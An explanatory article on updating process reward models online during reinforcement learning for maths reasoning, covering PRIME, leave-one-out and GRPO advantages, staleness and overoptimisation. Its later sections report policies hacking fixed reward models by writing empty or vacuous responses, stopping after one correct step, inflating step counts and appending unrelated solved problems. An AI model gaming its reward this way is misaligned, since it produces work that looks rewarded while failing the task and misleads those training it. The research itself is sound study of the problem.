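# Online updating of process reward models during reinforcement learning for reasoning

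## What is a process reward model, and what does updating it mean?

A process reward model (PRM) scores the intermediate steps of reasoning, usually reasoning that a language model writes on its way to an answer. Researchers use PRMs to pick the best of several finished solutions and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. This training changes what the language model writes, so a PRM trained on its early writing later has to score a different kind of text. Updating the PRM online means retraining it on new text while the language model is still being trained. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called PRIME that does this on every batch of mathematics and programming problems.

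### Rollouts, labels and advantages

The language model being trained is called the policy. Each training step begins with the policy writing several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch, such as a set of maths problems with known answers. A program called the outcome verifier then gives each rollout an outcome label, which is a score for the whole response, without checking the reasoning. In PRIME's experiments, a maths response gets 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, while a computer program gets the fraction of test cases it passes.

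The labels then have to become a change in the policy's weights. The standard tool for this is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; A_t\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response (a token is a word or a fragment of one). $J$ is the policy's average reward. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Cui and colleagues compute the advantage as the sum of all rewards from token $t$ onward, with an optional discount on later ones, minus a baseline $b$. When the only reward is the verifier's label, given at the last token, and there is no discount,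 every token in the response has the same advantage, which is the label minus $b$.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), gives a short proof. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so the probability-weighted average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Multiplying it by any $b$ that does not depend on the chosen token still gives zero. The baseline does reduce noise, because the numbers that weight the update become smaller and vary less.

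PRIME uses the leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), which compares a response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. With $K$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A^i = r(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(y^j)$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and the verifier returns 1, 1, 0, 0. For a correct response, the other three rewards average 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = +2/3. For a wrong response, the other three average 2/3, so its advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If three of the four responses are correct, each correct one gets +1/3 and the wrong one gets −1, so the rarer result carries the larger weight. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

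### One bad step

For example, a problem might ask for the total price of tickets for 2 adults and 3 children when an adult ticket costs 8 dollars and a child ticket costs half as much. One of the two failed rollouts might go as follows.

1. A child ticket costs 8 ÷ 2 = 4 dollars.
2. Two adult tickets cost 2 × 8 = 16 dollars.
3. Three child tickets cost 3 × 4 = 15 dollars.
4. Together that makes 16 + 15 = 31 dollars.

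The correct answer is 28, and the only mistake is in step 3. Step 4 adds correctly but uses step 3's wrong result. The update still gives every token an advantage of −2/3, so it makes the correct first two steps less likely by the same rule as the faulty multiplication. This is the credit-assignment problem, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes as the question of how to attribute an outcome to specific past actions.

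Over many rollouts the damage partly cancels. Steps 1 and 2 also appear in correct solutions, where they get a positive weight, and the policy gradient is right on average. But the averaging takes many samples, and more for longer responses. A response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also gets credit for all of it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained a model that had seen only five worked examples on final-answer correctness alone. Of its solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% contained a reasoning mistake. That figure is rough, since it falls to 7.9% if two human raters must both find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

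### Scoring the whole or the steps

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole response. It does the verifier's job by prediction, and so it can also score responses to problems whose answers nobody has supplied. A PRM gives a score to each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, train both with the same cross-entropy loss. For a PRM and a solution of $K$ steps it is

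$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the model's score for step $i$, between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is the step's label. An ORM has a single term in place of the sum, with the outcome label as its target.

When a PRM supplies the reward, a token's return (the total reward that follows it) is the sum of the scores of its own step and all later steps. Suppose a PRM gives the four ticket steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the baseline subtracts 0.5 from each. The steps then contribute +0.4, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, and summing from each step to the end gives advantages of 0, −0.4, −0.8 and −0.4. Step 3 now gets the largest penalty and step 1 gets none. Step 2 still gets −0.4, although nothing is wrong with it, because the bad steps come after it. Step scores therefore concentrate the penalty near the mistake, but not entirely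 on it, and discounting later rewards would concentrate it further.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards give denser feedback than outcome rewards, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

### Where the step labels came from

Human annotators provided the first step-level labels. Uesato and colleagues showed them a problem, the reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with PRM800K, for which human labellers checked each step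 of multi-step reasoning chains, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The results were good, but labelling was slow because the annotators had to understand the mathematics.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second reward model, using only outcome labels, to predict after each step whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K, but it was an early hint that outcome labels carry information about steps, which matters for later methods.

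*Math-Shepherd* replaced the annotators with sampling. It defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a language model called the completer continues the solution from that step to $N$ different endings, and a program checks how many reach the known answer. The soft estimate is the fraction that succeed. The hard estimate is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer with $N$ = 8 and labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, a harder benchmark. They trained their PRM on the hard labels because these fitted a standard language-modelling pipeline.

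These labels measure something slightly different from what the human annotators judged. If one of eight endings corrects 3 × 4 to 12 and fixes the ticket sum, step 3 gets a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1, even though the step is wrong. A correct step gets 0 if the problem is too hard for the completer. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge this noise but report that the labels still produce a good PRM. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) is more cautious, citing comparisons in which automatic step labels do worse than labels from humans or from language models acting as judges. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) still uses a PRM trained this way, with eight sampled continuations per step, as a baseline.

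### Fixed, refreshed, or updated on every batch

The simplest way to use a PRM in reinforcement learning is to keep its weights fixed while the policy trains. *Math-Shepherd* did this, training the PRM first and then using it to reward the policy step by step. With every update, the policy's outputs move further from the PRM's training data, and the PRM is not retrained on them.

A team can also pause training periodically to update the reward model on samples from the current policy. Uesato and colleagues did this in part of their study. In each round, their policy wrote 96 candidate solutions per problem, a filter or a reward model selected among them, and the policy trained on the selection. In the runs that began from a prompted base model, they retrained the reward model after every round, using only outcome labels. In the runs that began from a model already fine-tuned on human-written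 solutions, they kept the reward model fixed because, to their surprise, retraining had made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. All their runs with a human-labelled PRM were in this second group. The null result is weak evidence, since training lasted at most five rounds and they published no figures for the comparison. Reward models for human preferences have also been updated periodically, at a slower pace. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describe work at the AI company Anthropic that retrained preference models and policies roughly weekly on fresh human feedback and obtained substantially higher ratings from crowdworkers.

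PRIME updates the PRM on every batch. In each iteration, the same rollouts train both the policy and the PRM, so the PRM's newest training data always comes from the policy it is about to score. In the PRM literature, "online update" usually means this, though updating every few hundred steps also counts if it happens during the policy's training.

### Why a PRM is not a critic

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, already retrains a second model throughout training, called the critic or value model. The critic takes the response so far and predicts the return still to come. Its training loss is the squared difference between the prediction $V(s_t)$ and the return that followed. If the only reward is a 0-or-1 outcome label, the critic estimates the probability that the policy will reach the right answer from this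 point.

That is very nearly what *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels estimate, with the completer in place of the policy. The difference lies in what the algorithm does with the number. PPO builds its advantages from changes in the critic's prediction,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

written here without discounting. If the critic puts the chance of success at 0.75 before step 3 of the ticket problem and at 0.125 after it, that step gets −0.625. So a good critic does assign credit to steps. But add up the $\delta_t$ over the whole response and the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the verifier's label minus the prediction at the start. The critic can shift credit from one place in a response to another, and the total stays tied to the label.

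PRM scores have no such tie. They enter the sum as reward, so a response that scores high on every step has a high return whether or not the steps deserve it. If the PRM overrates some style of writing, the policy can increase its reward by adopting that style, which is a case of reward hacking. An inaccurate critic does less harm. If it is used only as a baseline, its errors add noise but not bias, by the same argument that applies to $b$. PPO usually relies on the critic's predictions more heavily than that, so the errors can bias the update, but the critic is still trained to predict the real return.

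The critic and the PRM also need retraining for different reasons. The critic predicts the chance of success from a given point, which changes as the policy changes. A PRM that judges correctness needs retraining because the policy's steps change during training. The standard for judging them stays the same, since 3 × 4 = 15 is an error whichever policy writes it.

Cui and colleagues decided against relying on a critic alone. They note that earlier work found critics hard to train well enough to make up for sparse rewards, and that a critic requires extra computation.

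### An old idea with an expensive ingredient

Training the reward model alongside the policy predates PRMs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari players from human judgements about which of two short video clips looked better. The reward model learned from these comparisons while the policy trained against its current predictions, and people kept judging new clips from the policy. Results were poor when the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A year later, Leike and colleagues argued more generally that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models, and they recommended giving feedback during training to address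 this.

Christiano and colleagues could do this because a comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. Labeling the steps of a mathematical argument requires someone who can follow it, and updating a PRM on every batch would require new step labels for each batch of rollouts. Estimating the labels from sampled continuations removes the need for annotators but requires extra rollouts for every step of every response. Cui and colleagues judged neither method scalable. PRIME instead uses what they call an implicit PRM, which learns to score individual tokens from outcome labels alone. The verifier has already produced those labels for the policy update.

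## Why does a fixed process reward model go stale?

A fixed process reward model (PRM) becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Researchers usually call this distribution shift, but it has three causes, and retraining does not fix them equally well. First, the policy starts to write text unlike the PRM's training data. Second, the policy's chance of finishing correctly from a given step changes, so scores that estimate this chance go out of date. Third, each policy update favours whatever the PRM overrates, so the policy produces more of it.

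### New text

A PRM learns from a sample of solutions, and its scores for solutions unlike that sample are extrapolations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Suppose that training solutions of 4, 6 and 8 steps are correct 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. A PRM that extends this trend gives a 10-step solution a score of 0.9. If the policy starts writing 10-step solutions and only 60% are correct, the PRM's scores for them are 0.3 too high on average.

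Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately from the others in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. They trained a PRM on reasoning steps for problems with images, leaving out a geometry collection called Geometry3K. On new examples from a source that was in the training data, the PRM's errors had some spread but centred on zero. On Geometry3K they were substantially larger, even though the same model had produced the labels for both sets. The experiment is only a stand-in for reinforcement learning because it tested the PRM on new problems, whereas in reinforcement learning the problems can stay the same while the policy's way of solving them changes.

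### Changed success rates

Many PRMs, including the one in *Math-Shepherd*, learn to estimate how often a model reaches the right answer from a given prefix, meaning the problem plus the solution so far. That rate depends on the model as well as the prefix. Suppose prefix A sets up an equation that needs a lot of algebra, and prefix B starts to list cases by hand. The old model finishes A correctly 20% of the time and B 40% of the time. After training, the new model finishes A correctly 80% of the time and B 50% of the time. A PRM that learned the old rates perfectly still gives A 0.2 and B 0.4, so it rewards the new model for choosing B, even though A now leads to the right answer more often.

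Qiao and colleagues write the PRM's error as a sum that separates this effect from ordinary inaccuracy:

$$r(c) - q_{\text{new}}(c) = \left[\,r(c) - q_{\text{old}}(c)\,\right] + \left[\,q_{\text{old}}(c) - q_{\text{new}}(c)\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is a prefix, $r(c)$ is its score, and $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the old and new models finish it correctly. The first bracket is the PRM's error about the model that produced its labels, including errors from new text. The second bracket remains even if that error is zero, and it is −0.6 for prefix A and −0.1 for prefix B.

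*Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels change the size of the problem. A prefix gets a label of 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, which has probability $1-(1-q)^8$ with eight continuations. This probability is 0.83 for A and 0.98 for B under the old model, but above 0.99 for both under the new model. A fresh PRM would therefore score them almost equally, while the stale one would still score B higher.

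A PRM trained on human judgements of correctness avoids this problem because those judgements don't depend on the policy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that labels from sampled continuations depend on the model that writes the continuations. More wrong steps would therefore get high labels if the policy learned to correct its own mistakes.

To test the effect of the model alone, Qiao and colleagues took prefixes from validation data and had a much weaker model continue each one 16 times. Their PRM's scores were too high on average for the weaker model. In reinforcement learning the policy usually gets stronger, so the second bracket should become negative and a fixed PRM should underrate the policy's chances. Underrating every prefix by the same amount would do little harm, but uneven changes, as with A and B, are harmful.

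Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) show in *Know What You Don't Know* how much a PRM's error can depend on the policy. They scored solutions from several models with one PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and estimated the true chance of success at each step by sampling continuations from the model that wrote the solution. Their main measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between the mean score and the actual success rate across bins of similar scores. The table gives this error for 500 problems from MATH and for the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a harder competition, along with each model's single-attempt accuracy.

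| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH accuracy | MATH calibration error | AIME accuracy | AIME calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14% | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 3% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |

On the same MATH problems, the PRM's error was almost three times as large for the weakest model as for the strongest, and most of the errors were overestimates. The models also write different text, so the comparison mixes changed success rates with new text. This PRM's training labels combined human and automatic judgements, so its score was only partly trained to be a probability of success, and part of the error comes from reading it as one. Park and colleagues compared finished models rather than following one policy through reinforcement learning, so their figures don't show how quickly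 a PRM goes stale.

### Selection for errors

A PRM can overrate the policy's responses even if its errors average zero across all responses. A response can score high because it is good or because the PRM overrates it, and the policy update makes both kinds more likely. Gao and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. Let a response's true quality $X$ and the reward model's error $Z$ be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and let the score be $X + Z$. Then the average true quality of responses with score $s$ is

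$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variances of quality and error are both 1, responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1, so on average half of their score is error. If the variance of the error is 1/3 instead, their average quality is 1.5.

In this simple case, true quality still rises whenever the score rises, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues found that, in practice, quality can eventually fall. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, either with PPO or by sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score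 rose and then fell, which is called overoptimisation.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the current one, a measure of how much the policy's outputs have changed. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly they turn into losses. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell.

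Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the policy producing text unlike the proxy's training data. Selection and new text therefore reinforce each other, because the policy moves towards unfamiliar text, particularly text that the reward model overrates.

Training the reward model on more labels before fixing it helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that optimisation can gain. It grows roughly in proportion to

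$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further risks overoptimisation without raising this limit. If $\log M$ is the smaller term, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 increases the possible gain by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

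The formula closely fitted the peak gains in tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A curve in $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments optimised by choosing or reweighting responses from a fixed policy, without training a new one. The theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, so it describes the ceiling for a fixed reward model but does not show how far fresh rollouts could raise it.

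### Ranking accuracy and calibration

A PRM is well calibrated if its scores match observed success rates, so that half of the responses it scores at 0.5 are correct. A fixed PRM can lose its calibration just because the policy succeeds more often.

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. One type of solution makes up 7% of the correct responses and 3% of the wrong ones, which is 21 of each, so a well-calibrated PRM scores it at 0.5. Training then raises the success rate to 60%, giving 600 correct responses and 400 wrong ones. If those percentages stay the same, 42 of the correct responses and 12 of the wrong ones are now of this type. The score should be 42/54, or 0.78, but the fixed PRM still gives 0.5.

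The policy's overall success rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, so its odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, have risen from 0.3/0.7 to 0.6/0.4, which is 3.5 times as high. The odds behind each score must therefore be multiplied by 3.5, so a score of 0.2 should now be 0.47, and a score of 0.9 should be 0.97. This assumes that correct and wrong responses each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed.

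That assumption rarely holds exactly, since the policy also writes new text. Park and colleagues tried three standard methods that apply one correction to all of a PRM's scores. They often helped for weak models whose scores were consistently too high, but typically failed on AIME, where the error varied between responses.

Multiplying all the odds by 3.5 doesn't change the order of the scores, so the stale PRM in this example keeps its ranking accuracy, which is how often it scores a correct response above an incorrect one. Ranking accuracy can be perfect even when calibration is very poor. A PRM that gives every correct response 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90 always ranks them correctly, but it assigns a 90% chance of success to responses that are all wrong. Conversely, a PRM that gives every response the policy's average success rate is perfectly calibrated overall but useless for ranking.

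Cui and colleagues measure PRM accuracy on pairs of correct and wrong responses, so it is a ranking accuracy. They report that it fell during training for a fixed PRM. Under the assumption above, a change in the success rate alone could not cause that fall.

Park and colleagues point out that ranking is enough when the only task is to pick the best of several finished solutions. Results from Qiao and colleagues are consistent with this. Their PRM, which combines several scores and gives more weight to the lower ones, cut average calibration error from 0.26 to 0.19 but raised accuracy in choosing among 16 solutions only from 55.0% to 56.5%.

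*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues that in training, a correct step only needs to score higher than an incorrect one. That ordering does determine the direction of the update, but the size of the gap determines its strength, and the size matters more when the method adds the scores to another reward.

### Adding learned scores to verifier labels

PRIME computes one advantage from the verifier's labels and another from the PRM's scores, each with its own leave-one-out baseline, and adds them. To see the effect of badly scaled scores, suppose four responses have labels 1, 1, 0 and 0, and for simplicity the PRM gives each whole response a single score, in order 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The PRM ranks three of the four correct–wrong pairs properly but puts the third response, which is wrong, above the second, which is correct.

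The third response gets −0.67 from the verifier's label. The other three PRM scores average 0.53, so it gets 0.8 − 0.53 = +0.27 from the PRM. The total is −0.40, so the update still makes this wrong response less likely. If all the PRM's scores were three times as large, their ranking would be the same, but the PRM's contribution would be +0.80 and the total +0.13, so the update would make this wrong response more likely. The scale can easily change like this because PRM scores need not be probabilities, and the total over a response can grow with its number of steps.

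The baseline removes errors that are the same for every response to a prompt. If the PRM overrates them all by 0.2, the baseline also rises by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. The 3.5-fold change in odds, however, does not shift every probability by the same amount. Scores of 0.5 and 0.9 differ by 0.40, but the corrected scores, 0.78 and 0.97, differ by only 0.19, so the stale PRM exaggerates the difference. If the PRM outputs log-odds instead, the correction adds about 1.25 to every score, and the baseline cancels it.

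The PRM's errors matter most when the verifier gives all four responses to a prompt the same label. The verifier's term is then zero, so the PRM alone determines the update, unless the method discards such prompts.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewards that combine outcome and process scores are complex to calibrate and may give conflicting signals. Step scores can distort training even when they carry less than half the weight. When *ScalePRM* (2025) weighted the average step score at 40% and the overall verdict at 60%, the policy's reward and number of steps both rose steadily.

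### What retraining can repair

Retraining the PRM on fresh rollouts addresses the problem of new text because the training data then includes what the policy currently writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model fitted to old samples generally stays wrong for the new policy even with unlimited data, so collecting more of the old data would not solve the problem.

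Retraining on labels from the current policy also corrects the PRM's estimates when success rates have changed. New rollouts through prefix A succeed 80% of the time, so the PRM can learn the new rate. Park and colleagues found some evidence for this when they retrained only the PRM's output layer, using success rates measured by continuing each model's own solutions. Calibration error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

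Fresh labels are still noisy, so a PRM trained on them has new errors. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, point out that a success rate from a few sampled continuations is only an estimate, and that sampling again from the same prefix could give a different one. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.125, and one from four has a standard deviation of 0.25.

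Retraining reduces selection but can't eliminate it, because some errors remain. Each round corrects mistakes in text that the policy has already written, and the next policy update favours whatever the retrained PRM still overrates. In the example with normally distributed errors, cutting the error variance from 1 to 1/3 reduces the overrating at a score of 2 from 1.0 to 0.5. The overrating reaches zero only if the PRM makes no errors.

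Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much repeated retraining helps. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each stage, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra term, $\beta d \log k$, is 2.3$\beta d$ for 10 stages and 4.6$\beta d$ for 100, so going from 10 stages to 100 adds only as much as going from one to 10. Retraining does not change $\alpha$, which includes the loss from selecting on random errors.

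This is a theoretical prediction that assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the stages become short enough, but they did not know how short. PRIME updates the PRM on every batch, which makes the stages very short, so the formula can't be used to estimate how much more PRIME gains than a method that retrains every 10 or 100 batches.

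## How have fixed process reward models fared in reinforcement learning?

Some policies trained against a fixed PRM ended up writing blank responses, while others beat policies trained on known correct answers. Five studies, all on mathematics, give enough detail to compare. When training failed, the PRM may have become less accurate as the policy changed, or it may have had serious faults from the start, which a better PRM or a better-designed reward could also have fixed.

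Four of the five studies use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Like RLOO, it compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt, but it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A^i = \frac{r^i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters when the reward is a learned score, because it can turn a tiny scoring error into a full-sized update. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are wrong and a PRM scores them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is about 0.017, so the fourth response gets an advantage of +1.73. It would get the same advantage if it were the only correct response and a verifier labeled the four 0, 0, 0 and 1.

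### When the PRM is the whole reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME. They took the reward from one of two public PRMs and used the correct answers only to monitor accuracy. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success after each step, so the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to locate the first mistake, so the reward was its lowest step score.

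With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy answered only with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which the PRM scored highly because it contains no mistake.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork PRM was rewarding by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average PRM score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The rest of the gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems barely changed. Those problems were also too hard for the policy, so nearly every group contained only wrong responses, and GRPO reinforced whichever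 one the PRM scored highest.

Stronger policies on easier problems collapsed too. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K and used it to reward three Qwen models on the harder problems in MATH, in runs of 532 iterations. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed after about 30 iterations and Qwen2.5-Math-7B in fewer than 50. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred. All three ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

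Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a slower collapse in *PAPO*. Their reward model is a general-purpose language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which reads the problem, a reference solution and the policy's response, then scores the whole response 0, 0.5 or 1. They call it a PRM because it judges the reasoning, although it doesn't score individual steps. Training Qwen2.5-7B on this score alone raised its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, from 32.8% to 44.0% after 300 steps. Responses then became much longer, and accuracy dropped to 29.6% by about step 600. Within another 100 steps it was 2.4%, while the reward climbed to its maximum of 1.

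Tan and colleagues sampled three responses from the collapsed policy to one number theory problem. All three began sensibly, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens they switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and solved that instead. Tan and colleagues think the policy had memorised a short, tidy solution that the judge would rate highly. They suggest that the collapse began when some long, wrong responses received a score above zero. GRPO then gave those responses positive advantages, and the policy produced more responses like them.

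### Rewards that favour stopping early

Gadetsky and colleagues also built a PRM without any human labels or known answers. They showed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct a batch of solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step and measured the probability the model assigned to those signs. The PRM learned to place the first error where it made the signs most probable. When they used this PRM to reward Qwen2.5-7B, hacking began at around iteration 100 and took a different form: the policy wrote one correct step and stopped. For example, when asked for the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote only that there were two cases, $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and the PRM gave this a score of 0.99.

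That score is arguably right, because the step is correct. The trouble is that the training method in these runs combined the step scores into a return that was approximately the lowest score in the response. If four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the full solution gets about 0.70, but the first step alone gets 0.98. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so stopping early never lowers the return. The same explanation fits the vacuous sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen run, because their reward was also a minimum.

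Averaging the step scores rewards splitting correct steps into smaller ones. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step earns 0.75, and splitting the three correct steps into nine raises that to 0.9. This splitting, called step inflation, is why the number of steps kept rising in *ScalePRM*. Another of its reward designs divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its whole solution into a single step. When the researchers set no rules on format, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM scored the appended problem and gave it a full score, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

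Even a perfectly accurate PRM creates an incentive to stop early or split steps, so retraining the PRM on step correctness would not remove that incentive. Making the reward also depend on the final answer would remove it.

### Fixed PRMs that beat verified answers

The unsupervised PRM that failed with Qwen2.5-7B worked with both mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both completed all 532 iterations with its scores as their only reward and showed no signs of hacking. The 1.5B model averaged 47.3% across MATH-500 (500 held-out MATH problems), OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, compared with 43.2% when the verifier's label was the only reward. The 7B model averaged 54.3%, compared with 52.6% with the verifier's label alone.

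The PRM trained on human labels also helped for a while. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.8% with it just before collapsing, again better than with the verifier. Finding that checkpoint takes hindsight, so the figure overstates the PRM's benefit, but it means the PRM's scores carried useful information for several hundred iterations.

Because the two PRMs had the same architecture and learned from the same solutions, Gadetsky and colleagues could investigate why one was much easier to hack. They trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised procedure, using step labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. Qwen2.5-7B still hacked it, this time by writing a complete solution as one long step, but the empty responses disappeared. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training procedure. The reason the human labels in PRM800K leave a PRM vulnerable to empty responses remains unexplained.

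The best-known success for a fixed PRM is in *ScalePRM*. Its 14-billion-parameter PRM, PRM-CoT, writes a short explanation of each step before judging it. The training labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which checked every solution 16 times without access to the correct answers. The label for each step was the majority vote of these checks. The researchers fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems.

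The policy averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks when trained with PRM-CoT as the reward, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from verified answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of the advantage over verified answers comes from three small competition sets. The gap on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers is 3.3 points each, or one problem out of 30.

PRM-CoT's reward in this result was also for the whole solution rather than each step. The policy received only the PRM's final yes or no, and every token got the same advantage. A version called Selective Advantage used the step judgements to skip updates on steps judged correct in failed solutions and steps judged wrong in successful ones. It averaged 44.0% on MATH-500 and the two AIME papers, against 41.1% with the final verdict alone, but it needed a penalty on the number of steps to prevent step inflation. Writing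 out explanations mattered more than judging steps. Without explanations, the same kind of PRM reached 34.0% on this measure, about the same as a model trained to give only the final verdict (33.5%).

### Letting the verifier decide when the PRM counts

One safeguard is to keep the verifier's label in the reward. Gadetsky and colleagues added it to the PRM's reward for 10% of the training data, following earlier work on the same training method. This did not prevent any of the collapses with the human-labelled PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier than it did without the label. The label had the same weight as the PRM's reward, and for the other 90% of the data nothing counteracted the PRM's reward.

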